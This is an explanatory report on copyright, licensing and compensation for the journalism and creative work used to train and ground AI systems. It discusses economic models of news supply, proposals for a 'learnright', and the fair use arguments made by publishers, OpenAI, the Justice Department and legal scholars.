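# Paying for the Information That Trains AI: Licensing, Compensation, and What Journalists and Creators Stand to Gain

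## How AI systems use journalism and creative work

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or video on request. Companies build them from enormous collections of existing work, including news articles, books, photographs, songs, code and web pages. Copyright covers much of this material, and developers have often used it without permission or payment. Their products now answer questions that people used to look up on a newspaper's site or in a reference book. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, asked the public how the law should treat these practices and received more than 10,000 comments. The Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) says some people warn that requiring licenses would stifle the technology, because developers could not negotiate for so much material with so many owners. Others fear that unpaid training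 will make it harder for creators to earn a living. Judging these concerns requires knowing what kind of product a news story or a song is, what the law protects in it, and what an AI system does with it.

### Why information is hard to sell

Economists call a news story an information good because it costs a lot to produce once and almost nothing to copy. Suppose a regional newspaper spends 30,000 euros, mostly on a reporter's time, to find out that a water company released raw sewage into a river on 214 days last year and declared only 90 of them. If 20,000 people pay 2 euros each for the story, the paper earns 40,000 euros and can afford another investigation like it. But if a rival site copies the text on the morning it appears, the rival has no reporter to pay, so it can charge 10 cents and still make money. The newspaper must then match that price or lose its readers. At 10 cents, the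 same 20,000 readers bring in 2,000 euros, and the paper loses 28,000.

*Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025) makes the general argument that copiers avoid the fixed cost of producing a work and can enter the market freely, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of one more copy, which online is about zero. The damage depends on how fast the copiers arrive. A producer with a few weeks' head start may recover the fixed cost, but a newspaper may not have time to, because its product goes stale in a day or two.

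Information is hard to sell for reasons besides copying. The economist Hal Varian lists the difficulties in a passage that appears in the blog post *hal varian on information goods presaging a discussion on news* (2009). Buyers have to experience information before they know what it is, but once they have read the sewage story, they no longer need to buy it. Sellers get around this with previews, reviews and reputation. Varian also points out that one person reading a story leaves no less of it for others, and that sellers cannot always exclude people who have not paid.

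Copyright is one remedy. It gives the owner the sole right to copy the work, which keeps the rival site out and lets the newspaper charge more than a copy costs. But copyright also has drawbacks, as Lutes explains. A reader who would have paid 1 euro goes without, although serving that reader costs nothing. Other writers and researchers also need existing work to make new work, so expensive access raises their costs. For these reasons, copyright expires and allows some copying without permission. In the United States, the main rule allowing such copying is fair use, which courts apply by weighing four factors.

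Newspapers never relied on copyright alone for revenue, because they sold news bundled with advertising and everyday information. *Copyright Protections for Press Publishers* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2022) reports that classified advertising once supplied more than half of a newspaper's revenue, and that sports scores and cinema times drew in readers whose money also paid for investigations. Online services began offering classifieds, scores and cinema times for free well before generative AI arrived.

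Pearce, in *The simple economic paradox wrecking the news*, connects the news industry's trouble to a 1980 paper on financial markets by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. A trader who pays to learn something valuable profits only while others do not know it. Once the market has spread the information to everyone, the trader gets no return on the expense, so people stop paying to find things out. Pearce sees the paywalls of the *New York Times* and Bloomberg as a similar case, since the news firms that benefit most from original reporting limit how widely it spreads. The parallel is loose, because a trader profits from a secret and a newspaper from an audience, but in both cases cheaper ways of spreading information also weaken the incentive to gather it.

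### What copyright protects

Copyright protects the particular words, images or sounds that someone chose, but not the facts or ideas they convey. American law does not let the first person to report a fact own it, because that person discovered the fact rather than created it. Copyright also does not cover titles, short phrases, or the wording of a fact that can be stated in only a few ways. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, likewise excludes "news of the day".

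Copyright lets the newspaper stop a rival from reprinting the sewage story, but not from writing in fresh words that the company released sewage on 214 days and declared 90. Nearly all of the 30,000 euros was spent finding those two numbers, which anyone may repeat, while the sentences that copyright does protect took perhaps a day to write. With a novel or a song, most of what the audience wants is in the expression, so someone who borrows only the idea has not taken much of it.

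News publishers therefore have the least control over the part of their product that costs the most to produce. Rival papers and broadcasters were rewriting their stories long before AI, but that took a person about an hour, and a model can do it in seconds for each person who asks.

### Training, retrieval and output

People who complain that an AI system "used" an article may mean that the developer trained a model on it, that the system fetched it to answer a question, or that the system's reply repeated it or took its place. The same article can be used in all these ways, and a price or legal ruling for one use may not apply to another.

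AI developers first use journalism and creative work to train models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them to make the model better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The developer downloads the sewage story along with a vast number of other pages, converts them to a standard format, and filters and cleans the collection. Cleaning removes clutter such as "next" buttons and, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes, sometimes the name of the author or owner. The developer copies the finished dataset to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. After each batch, software measures how far the model's predictions were from the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

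After training, a developer could delete its copy of a news story and the model would still work. The model usually keeps only a faint statistical trace of the story, mixed with traces of everything else in the data. In early 2025 Lutes reported that researchers had no practical way to work out how much a single work had affected a model. But a model can also memorise a passage and reproduce it almost word for word, especially when the text occurs many times in the data, as a widely reprinted news story may. One study that the Copyright Office cites found that a language model had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training dataset, which held more than 200 million documents. Developers describe memorisation as a rare fault. In the Office's view, assembling the dataset clearly involves copying in the legal sense, but the finished weights are a copy only where the model has memorised a substantial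 part of a work's protected expression.

A model's training data ends on some date, so it does not include stories published later. Retrieval, also called grounding, lets an AI system draw on those stories. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user asking Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys. The model writes a search query. The system sends it to a search engine, fetches the full text of the top results, including articles from CBS and *Billboard*, and adds that text to the question. The model then writes its answer from the articles. Some systems search pages that the developer copied beforehand instead of the live web, but both methods involve making copies.

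When a person asks how often the water company polluted the river, the system goes through the same steps and copies the sewage story again to answer that question. Retrieval is much easier to charge for than training because the system records which pages it fetched, so the developer can link to them and count them. The count rises as more people ask. Licensing deals have been moving toward payment for retrieval, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

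The output is the reply that the user sees. The model might reproduce three paragraphs of the sewage story, either from its weights or from the fetched page, and the Copyright Office thinks that output so close to an original likely infringes. It might instead give the two numbers in its own wording, with a link. Or a user might ask for a feature about river pollution, and the model might write one that resembles no particular article but competes with the newspaper's articles for readers. Market dilution, the theory that the law should treat such a feature as harm to the original, is among the most contested ideas in the dispute.

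The reply that gives only the two numbers is the hard case for news. It contains little or nothing that copyright protects, even though the system copied the whole article to produce it. Many readers who see the reply will not need the article. The newspaper can most easily base a legal claim on the copying, which readers don't see, but its commercial loss comes from the reply.

### Content in exchange for visits

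Publishers had been letting machines copy their pages for a couple of decades before chatbots appeared. A search engine crawls a site, indexes its text and shows searchers a headline with a line or two beneath it. The engine normally pays no fee, but it sends the publisher visits, known as referral traffic, which can bring in advertising income or subscriptions. A Google representative told the U.S. Copyright Office that this was a "meaningful and profound exchange of value", and the company estimated that it sent news publishers about 24 billion clicks a month. A 2019 Deloitte study of France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom valued each visit from Google at 4 to 6 euro cents. At that rate, 50,000 visits from Google to the sewage story would bring in 2,000 to 3,000 euros, a useful sum but far less than the story cost.

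Publishers disputed the terms all along. An economist working for their American trade body replied that Google was taxing the traffic "at a monopoly rate", and others complained that many readers read only the headline. Still, most publishers stayed in Google's results, and Varian's point about previews helps explain why. The snippet showed searchers enough to make them want the article, but usually not enough to replace it.

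An AI answer gives the reader more than a snippet does. A reader who wanted to know about the river now has the two numbers and no particular reason to click. The Media Copilot adds that the AI company keeps the interface, the data and the relationship with the person asking, all of which a publisher could once build up from repeat visits. How many visits publishers have lost this way is disputed.

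Publishers have difficulty opting out of AI answers when the company that provides them also runs the dominant search engine. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority addressed this with its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), which obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. Under the requirement, a site can leave AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts in its search results, and remain in ordinary search. Google has said it will extend the controls worldwide, as Stan reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026).

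The British rule also treats different uses of publishers' content separately. Google must let publishers refuse fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected material, and must credit them with clear links in AI results, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*. Google already had a separate control for training, Google-Extended, which PPC Land describes in *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. Abu-Fadel (2026) found in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* that some publishers were waiting to use the new opt-out until they had seen the click figures that Google had to supply by 3 December.

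### Who the parties are

People in this debate often use "publishers" and "creators" interchangeably, but the person who made a work may not own its copyright. The creator is the person who made the work, and the rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright. Under American law, the employer counts as the author of what a staff reporter writes on the job, so the newspaper owns the sewage story. A freelancer keeps the copyright unless a written agreement gives it to the publisher, and press photographers usually keep theirs, according to their association. If an AI company pays for the story, the fee goes to the newspaper, and copyright gives the reporter no claim on it. The photographer whose picture ran beside the text may have to make a separate deal.

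Creators and rightsholders may not want the same thing. In Lutes's example, a musician may care more about keeping control of the work and its integrity, while a record label may welcome a technology that makes music cheaper to produce.

Platforms that host other people's work also make deals with AI companies. Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that puts a request-a-quote button inside the AI answer, so a question about plumbers can bring Yelp business. The deal is with Yelp, not with the customers who wrote the reviews.

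AI developers also differ from one another. Some train models from scratch, while others take weights that another firm has released and train them further, as the search company Perplexity did with Meta's Llama 3. Google is several parties at once because it develops models, runs a search engine that sends readers to publishers, and hosts other people's videos on YouTube. Lutes also counts the public as a party, since people want both plenty of new work and cheap access to it.

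There are four broad positions on whether and how AI developers should pay for training material. Many publishers, authors and artists want developers to get permission before copying their work and to pay a price the owner accepts. Most developers, along with some scholars and open-access advocates, think training should require neither permission nor payment. Others would let anyone train on a work without the owner's consent, but make developers pay a rate set by law, through a statutory licence or a levy. A fourth group wants an organisation to negotiate prices with AI firms on behalf of many producers and decide how to divide the money.

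## The case for requiring permission and payment

People who want AI developers to ask permission and pay for what they use often argue that fairness to creators requires it. They also argue that if developers pay nothing for information, everyone will end up with less of it. Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia University, modeled this second argument mathematically in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025).

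### A model of the supply of news

The model has producers and readers. Producers, such as newspapers, broadcasters and websites, publish new information that may be true or false, and false information costs less to make. Everything they publish joins a common stock that anyone can draw on, and the stock shrinks as old information goes out of date. Readers decide how much time to spend looking for new information. They spend more when producers publish more, although each addition attracts less extra time than the one before. Some readers always recognise and ignore false information. The others cannot tell it from true information, so they divide their time according to how much each producer publishes.

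Readers in the model don't pay. Producers earn money from advertising and data, in proportion to the time readers spend with them. When readers get the same information from a search engine, a social network or an AI system, the producer earns nothing.

AI changes this arrangement in four ways. It makes information cheaper to process and pass on, and it diverts readers' time from producers. It also makes falsehoods cheaper to produce relative to true reporting, and it changes how many readers can tell the difference, since people can use AI both to disguise falsehoods and to detect them.

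The clearest result in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model is that diverting more of readers' time to intermediaries always reduces the amount of true information. With the settings they use for their charts, the amount of new information that producers make is (1 − λ) × v ÷ c, where λ is the share of readers' time that goes to intermediaries, v is the value readers place on new information, and c measures the cost of producing it. If λ rises from 20 to 40 per cent, producers' share of the time falls from 80 to 60 per cent, so the same reporting earns a quarter less and producers do less of it. Solving the model for these values gives a long-run stock of information about a fifth smaller. The stock shrinks by less than a quarter because scarcer news is worth more relative to its cost. The size of the effect depends on the settings.

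The decline can also turn into a sudden failure. Reporters build on earlier reporting, so the two economists assume that new information becomes very expensive to produce when little already exists. With the settings used in their charts, once intermediaries take just over half of readers' time, producers can no longer replace information as fast as it goes out of date, and the stock dwindles to nothing. They call this informational collapse. They chose the settings for illustration, so "just over half" is not a forecast for the real news business, but the sudden drop comes from their assumption about costs and would appear with other numbers too. A temporary shock can also cause this collapse if it pushes the stock low enough, because producers would need the lost information to recover.

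Faster processing by AI can increase or reduce news production. AI may let a reporter search ten thousand documents in an afternoon, which lowers the cost of a story. It also spreads the story sooner, and a story is worth less to its original producer when everybody has it within minutes. Production rises if the cost falls by more than the value and shrinks if it falls by less. Even when production shrinks, readers may be better informed for a while, because they can find and use more of what exists.

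Whether producers publish falsehoods depends on how much a false story costs to produce and how many readers it can fool. In the model, if all readers value news equally, everyone can publish only the truth, with no producer gaining by changing course, on one condition. The share of readers who can spot a falsehood, plus the cost of a false story as a fraction of the cost of a true one, must be greater than one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of readers can spot falsehoods and a false story costs half as much as a true one. The sum is 1.1, and producers stick to the truth. If AI cuts the cost of a false story to 35 per cent of a true one, the sum is 0.95, and at the chart settings about a third of new information is false. If the cost falls to 20 per cent, about 86 per cent is false.

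The possible outcomes are therefore truth, a mixture of truth and lies, and collapse, which can happen even if nobody lies. In Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth* (2026), an interview published by a Spanish foundation, Stiglitz says society is now in the mixed case, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage". He and Ventura-Bolet think AI is making the mixture worse. They presume that AI helps people disguise falsehoods more than it helps others detect them, though they call this an open question. They are more confident that AI makes lying relatively cheap.

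### What the model leaves out

Some of these results would weaken in a fuller model. This one leaves out subscriptions, so it may overstate the harm to a newspaper that relies on them, although such a paper also needs visitors it can persuade to subscribe. The model also leaves out reputation. If readers abandoned an outlet for years after catching it in a lie, lying would be less profitable, and AI would have to make falsehoods even cheaper to produce before producers turned to them.

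Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, adds that science and industrial research draw on grants, patents and licences as well as attention, so losing readers to AI may hurt them less than it hurts news. AI may also send some producers more readers than it takes, and Li asks for a threshold that would show when the gain outweighs the loss. Li writes that readers cannot tell how large the effects might be without even a rough calibration. The model uses no data, so it cannot measure how many visits publishers have lost.

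The AI firms in the model make no choices, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that a monopolist would limit how much attention it took from producers because it would need them to keep producing. Competing firms might not, and could bring about the collapse. This gives advocates of payment a reason to want a law. Every developer benefits from continued reporting, but one that pays for it voluntarily bears the cost while its rivals use it free. *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2026) argues that AI only has to become good enough to ruin the incentives for human reporting before it is good enough to replace the reporters, so the danger does not depend on AI becoming extraordinarily capable.

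The model also contains no licence fee, so the economists recommend payment without having tested it there. But the equations indicate what sort of fee would help. If AI firms paid producers for diverted time at the rate advertisers pay for visits, producers would earn as much as before and do as much reporting. A lump sum for a newspaper's archive would not restore reporting in the model, because producers decide how much to report based on what one more story would earn, and the lump sum is the same however much they report. A real newspaper might use the lump sum to avoid closing, but the model does not include closures.

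### What a fee would have to cover

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper spends 40,000 dollars investigating nursing homes that falsify their inspection records. Advertising brings in 20 dollars per thousand visits, so the paper needs 2 million visits to cover the cost. If AI answers reduce visits from 2 million to 1.4 million, a 30 per cent cut, the story earns 28,000 dollars and the paper loses 12,000 dollars.

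Reporting costs vary widely. In a court brief, the News/Media Alliance (2025), a trade body for American publishers, cited an estimate that a detailed or investigative news story costs $400 to $12,000. It also cited a two-year investigation into the painkiller acetaminophen that cost about $750,000.

A fee of 12,000 dollars would close the gap in the example, since each of the 600,000 lost visits would have earned 2 cents in advertising. AI products may also answer people who would never have gone to the newspaper's site. If they draw on the story 3 million times, 0.4 cents per answer is enough. It would be natural for the companies whose products gave the answers to pay the fee, in proportion to how many each gave. A company that gave half of them would owe 6,000 dollars, which it could try to recover from its subscribers or advertisers.

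This reasoning does not apply to everyone publishers want to charge. If a company trained a model on the story but its product never answers questions about nursing homes, it did not cause any of the missing visits. To charge that company, publishers have to argue that it copied their work and profits from it, or that they could have sold it a licence.

The fee also would not pay for reporting that advertising never supported. If the same investigation had drawn only 50,000 visits, it would have earned 1,000 dollars. A 30 per cent fall would cut that by 300 dollars, and a fee that replaced the loss would still leave the paper 39,000 dollars short.

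The newspaper also has to get the developer to agree. Ventura-Bolet points out in the Ethosfera interview that a small publisher facing a very large AI firm has little power over the price. Stiglitz mentions Australia's approach, which requires bargaining in good faith and lets the weaker side appeal to the competition authority. The right to refuse matters even to a publisher who wants to sell, because a developer that is allowed to use the work without permission has little reason to pay much for it.

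### Licences that developers already buy

Developers object that they could never license material on the scale they need. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that licensing every copyrighted work on the internet was "effectively impossible". Matthew Stratton, formerly deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, answers in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (2025) that most of those works are irrelevant. He considers only professional work, which for text comes mainly from publishers and news organisations.

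On that narrower question, the number of contracts looks manageable. Books3, a pirated dataset that large developers used for training, held about 190,000 books, and a licence with a single publisher can cover more than 100,000 titles. For news, Stratton relies on a study of WebText, OpenAI's collection of web pages, and two public re-creations of it. Fifteen news groups, including Gannett, News Corp and the New York Times Company, accounted for roughly 10 to 13 per cent of the web addresses that the study could examine. A single buyer can also handle far more than fifteen contracts, as Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, had reached agreements on AI use with nearly 4,000 news publishers by December 2024.

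Stratton finds further support in what the industry told the Copyright Office. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave blog posts, social media threads and customer reviews as examples of material that developers could not reasonably license. Stratton notes that its list did not include books or newspapers. Meta argued that a model performs equally well without any particular work, as long as the whole collection is large and varied. Stratton concludes that a developer who fails to reach a deal with one publisher can do without that publisher's work. He is probably right, but that also leaves the publisher with little bargaining power.

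Publishers' argument relies most on the deals developers have already signed. By November 2025 the News/Media Alliance had counted more than 100 licences between copyright holders and AI developers, and believed many more were unannounced. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Perplexity and Mistral have all bought licences from publishers, according to a publishers' brief in a music copyright case against Anthropic, quoted by MediaPost. In August 2026 the Association of American Publishers argued to a California court, in the brief accompanying its *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), that a working market for text exists and is expanding, and that this benefits both AI development and the public. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for copyright owners, makes the same claim in his title, *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's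 the Backbone* (2026).

The number of deals may understate how many licences developers would buy if they had to. When American courts judge fair use, they consider how the copying affects the work's market or value. Developers who license openly help to show that a market for training licences exists, which weakens their own fair use defence. Stratton thinks this is why some developers sign selectively, keep deals private, or describe them as agreements about access.

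The law professor Matthew Sag draws the opposite conclusion from the same deals in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that a licence that grants access or avoids a lawsuit does not establish a broader market, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible. The deals show that large publishers and developers can agree terms, but they show little about the bloggers, forum users and amateur photographers whose work is also in the training data. Stratton leaves open whether such people need another arrangement.

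Stratton also favours licences because he thinks authors and publishers should decide who uses their work and how, and should be free to turn down a deal whose terms they dislike. More than 30,000 people signed a statement in October 2024 calling unlicensed training a major and unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind the works. The signatories included the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the musician Thom Yorke.

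### A new right over machine learning

A licence to train AI on a work is worth buying only if the law forbids training without one, and American courts are still deciding case by case whether it does. To avoid depending on those rulings, the law professor Frank Pasquale, the management scholar Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting ask lawmakers in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025) to create a "learnright", an exclusive right to license the use of a work for training AI.

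American copyright law gives owners six exclusive rights, including the rights to copy a work, distribute it and perform it in public, but none covers learning from a work. An owner who objects to training therefore has to base the complaint on the copies the developer made during training, and the developer can argue that fair use permits them. The learnright would be a seventh exclusive right, covering training itself. Congress would have to decide whether fair use limits the new right, as it limits the existing ones. If fair use did apply, much of the current dispute would recur.

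The proposal starts from the view that copyright law let people learn freely from others' work on the assumption that learners would be human. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, point out that no person could take in thousands of artists' work, remember it and produce variations on demand. A student who learns from a novelist does the novelist little harm, but a company whose model learns from millions of books and articles can sell output that competes with all of them, even if it copies none of their sentences. Fair use concerns whether the law should excuse a copy, while the harm that worries Malone and Pasquale comes from what the machine learned.

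Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet make the related argument that fair use was not designed to address whether a use leaves the public better or worse informed, and that courts may be doing real harm by extending it naively. Stiglitz told *Fortune* more bluntly that "AI is basically stealing information from legacy media" (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade*).

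Stiglitz also joined a brief for the plaintiffs in the combined lawsuits of the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. It was one of 56 briefs from outsiders that Judge Sidney Stein accepted on 6 November 2026, after the parties had asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. Publishers' associations and the screenwriters' unions also backed the plaintiffs. The American Library Association and the Authors Alliance, a group for writers who want their work to circulate widely, backed the defendants, so there are writers' organisations on both sides.

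Malone and Pasquale would leave learnright prices to the market. A clearing house could collect the fees, as ASCAP does in the United States by charging radio stations and venues for playing music and passing the money to songwriters and publishers. Alternatively, creators could choose among competing brokers, some specialising in news and others in fiction or art. Large developers would pay more than start-ups. Creators would have to opt in, so developers would not need to trace the owner of every forum post, but anyone who had not heard of the scheme would be unprotected.

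For enforcement, auditors would examine what a company fed into its models, since tracing an output back to its sources is much harder. Employees who reported unlicensed use would be rewarded, and penalties would be well above the fee the company had avoided. Malone and Pasquale also appeal to unjust enrichment, a legal principle under which someone who benefits unfairly at another's expense must pay restitution even if the two had no contract. They think it justifies compensation regardless of copyright's current limits.

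News publishers might gain less from the learnright than novelists or illustrators because the right, as proposed, covers training. An AI system that fetches a newspaper's latest story to answer a question has not been trained on it, so the newspaper would still need to rely on its existing right to control copying.

### Facts that nobody owns

Even a licence that also covered retrieval would not cover the facts, which are what most readers come for. Supporters of payment recognise this. Pasquale and colleagues observe that AI systems can paraphrase news without breaking copyright law, and the News/Media Alliance accepts that anyone may write an original account of the facts.

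Suppose the newspaper asks developers for a total of $12,000 for the nursing-home story. By noon, ten other sites have reported its findings in their own words, and one of them, which did not have to pay for the investigation, offers its version for $200. A developer that wants only the findings has no reason to pay the newspaper more than that.

Publishers reply that an AI system still has to copy somebody's page to get this morning's news, as the News/Media Alliance points out in its brief, and that they can charge for that copy through a licence. A newspaper can sell a developer access to its page without claiming to own what the page reports. Its page may be the only one with the story for the first hour or so, and later it may still be the one with the documents and corrections.

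The reply is strongest for exclusive, specialised or fast-moving reporting and weakest for findings that many sites repeat the same day. It also depends on courts agreeing that copying a page to answer a question requires a licence.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet do not expect licences to solve the whole problem. They note that even strong intellectual property law does not stop readers from telling others what an article said. In the Ethosfera interview, Stiglitz therefore supports both payment by AI firms and government support for the media, arguing that society has to finance a public good at least partly with public money. In their 2026 article, he and Ventura-Bolet propose raising that money through digital taxes and distributing it through independent institutions. Public money could pay for the nursing-home investigation even if every reader learned the result from a free rewrite.

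Public money also carries risks for a newspaper that investigates the government. The Ethosfera interviewer cited Spain, where state advertising can supply 16 per cent of a media company's revenue and governments can use it to reward friendly outlets. Stiglitz replied that he prefers direct support for public media, with rules that protect their independence, and said this has worked in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

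## The case for training without payment

Some supporters of training without a licence, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, accept that AI may cost writers and artists money. EFF says creators have "a legitimate gripe", but that expanding copyright will not protect their jobs from automation. OpenAI, which faces lawsuits from the *New York Times* and a group of novelists, denies that AI has harmed the novelists. Both organisations think copyright already allows a company to train a model on published work.

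AI companies' allies outside the technology industry include the Authors Alliance and libraries. The Library Copyright Alliance filed its *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025) with EFF and others, supporting Ross Intelligence, a legal search company that Thomson Reuters had sued. Matthew Sag's brief in the OpenAI litigation formally supports neither party but accepts much of OpenAI's argument.

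On 1 September 2026 the federal government also sided with OpenAI, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The government can file such a statement in a case to which it is not a party, and the judge is free to ignore it (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). The department disagreed with the U.S. Copyright Office, calling its reasoning on market harm "threadbare".

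### What a model takes from a book

OpenAI judges a model in training mainly by how well it predicts text it has never seen. A model that had only memorized its training text would do badly on this test.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the novelists' case, argues that training extracts patterns of language and common facts, which nobody owns. The company has to copy a novel to extract them, but no reader sees the copy. Sag calls this non-expressive use because the copying does not communicate the author's expression to anyone.

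American courts have allowed similar copying. Google scanned millions of books to build a search tool that showed users a few lines at a time. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that this was fair use, even though experts for the authors suing Google could piece together 16 per cent of a book from the snippets. Another court let a company copy students' essays to detect plagiarism.

OpenAI also offers evidence that its models rarely repeat the novelists' words. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the 212 books in the case and found 14 passages, 12 of them 32 words or shorter. The novelists' expert instead fed the models passages from the books and told them to continue word for word. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest passage the models produced was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 per cent of the novel.

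These results are good evidence that people do not use ChatGPT to read those books for free, but weaker evidence about copying in general, because most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with those 212 books. The results also do not cover answers that draw on newspaper articles the system fetches. Sag thinks such answers contain enough quotation and light paraphrase that some may infringe copyright.

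Publishers and authors reply that Google's tool helped people find a book, whereas a language model can write something that people read instead of the book. Stratton argues that developers sought out books and articles for their expressive content. A model that writes a good mystery has learned from how mystery writers put sentences together, even if it repeats none of their sentences.

OpenAI's account of training is nevertheless right in a limited sense, because training on a novel does not by itself show the novel to anyone. How the finished model affects the novelist's sales is a separate question, which the Justice Department tries to keep out of the case by treating training and output as separate uses. It argues that training shows nothing to the public and so cannot replace the original.

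But the department does not keep the two apart when it counts benefits. It credits training with the stories and songs that people make with a model, while treating competition from the same stories and songs as irrelevant. It defends the difference by saying that copyright does not recognise competition from works that copy no protected expression as a harm, whichever use the court examines. Its position therefore depends on rejecting market dilution, the theory that a flood of AI output can count as harm to the works used in training.

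### New works that compete with old ones

Judge Vince Chhabria set out the dilution theory in 2025 in a case against Meta, although Meta won. Critics of the theory point to the rule that copyright protects an author's expression, not the author's share of the market. Julia Quinn cannot stop the sale of a new romance novel that takes readers from her *Bridgerton* series but copies none of its expression. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) describes a brief in which EFF gives this example and says the answer is the same if the rival author wrote with the help of AI.

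Kang, who writes for the Authors Alliance, fears that courts would apply the dilution rule beyond AI. A video game case shows how the rule could spread. In the early 1990s, Accolade copied code from Sega's games to learn how to make games for Sega's console, then sold games that competed with Sega's. An appeals court ruled that the copying was fair use. If competition from new, non-infringing works counted as harm, Sega would have had a stronger case, and so might other companies whose rivals study their products.

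The Justice Department cites Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. On Chhabria's logic, the department says, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. This overstates the theory, which would make competition one consideration in deciding whether the original copying was fair. Didion's books could hardly have flooded the market for Hemingway's, so a court applying the theory would probably have excused her typing.

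Supporters of the theory reply, much as Malone and Pasquale do, that a machine works on a scale no person can match. According to Kang, creative-industry unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about losing Amazon sales to the company's models as the models improved. OpenAI answers that copyright does not count this kind of harm, however much of it there is.

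The fear that the rule would spread to other activities is a good reason for judges to be cautious, since they decide new cases by comparing them with old ones, but it is a weaker objection to legislation. Congress could write a rule for machine learning alone, as supporters of a "learnright" propose, without affecting video games or typing exercises.

OpenAI adds that the novelists have not lost sales. Its economist, Gregory Leonard, found no general decline in the sales trend of their books after OpenAI launched its products. He also compared more than 100 of the books with others that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no significant difference. The comparison could detect harm limited to the books used in training, but it would probably miss dilution, because a large number of AI novels would take readers from every novel, including those in the comparison group. The plaintiffs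 are also well-known authors such as John Grisham, whose readers look for them by name, so their sales are weak evidence about the sales of less famous writers.

### Losses that no single work explains

The same difficulty underlies Sag's objection that copyright gives rights to individuals while dilution is a collective harm. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 romance novelists have books in a model's training data, and AI romances take a fifth of everyone's sales. The other 4,000 lose the same share as the 6,000, and so does a novelist who publishes a first book next year. If the developer had left out any one of the 6,000, that novelist would still have lost the sales.

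In this example, a copyright claim would compensate the wrong people. It could bring money to the 6,000, some of whom may have retired, but none to the 4,000 or the newcomer. Dividing the money among the 6,000 would also be hard, since no single book caused the loss.

The fair use test leaves some room for collective effects, because courts ask what would happen if copying like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread". A single newspaper could therefore argue about the effect of every developer doing what OpenAI did. The Justice Department accepts that this question can matter, but only for competition from works similar enough to replace the original. Sag also leaves room, in appropriate circumstances, for a claim of "indirect expressive substitution", which is narrower than dilution.

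Sag's objection is a persuasive reason to look beyond copyright for a remedy, but it gives no reason to doubt that the 10,000 novelists have lost money. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model has the same structure, since it concerns a danger to the whole supply of reporting, and much of the loss would come from stories that nobody writes.

### The licence fee that nobody paid

Publishers can also point to a simpler loss, the licence fee that the developer could have paid and did not. Suppose a newspaper says it would have charged 10,000 dollars for training on its archive. The developer owed that money only if it needed permission, which is what the court has to decide, so using the unpaid fee to prove that it needed permission is circular.

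Every fair use costs the owner the fee that the user did not pay. If that loss alone made copying unfair, no copying could be fair. The Supreme Court warned of this "danger of circularity" in 2021, when it allowed Google to reuse code from Oracle's Java software.

This version of the argument is sound. OpenAI also makes a broader one, that an owner can never count lost licence fees as harm when a use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose, even if other companies are buying licences for that use. Two federal judges also refused to count lost training fees in June 2025.

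The circularity argument would go too far if it meant that lost licence fees never counted. A copy shop could then sell students photocopied chapters and tell publishers who pointed to their permissions income that it owed no fee until a court said so. In a 1996 case that Stratton cites, an appeals court did count lost licence income against a copy shop, because the publishers were already selling such licences. OpenAI can reply that photocopies do the same job as the book, whereas training does not. But that defence relies on the difference in purpose, and the circularity argument adds nothing to it.

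Federal courts in New York, where OpenAI's case is being heard, use a test between the two extremes, under which lost licence income can count if the market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". OpenAI says a market for training on novels fails this test because arranging a licence would cost more than any one book adds to the model. RIAA, the record labels' trade body, argues in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that a workable market for training licences already exists for music and removes the danger of circularity.

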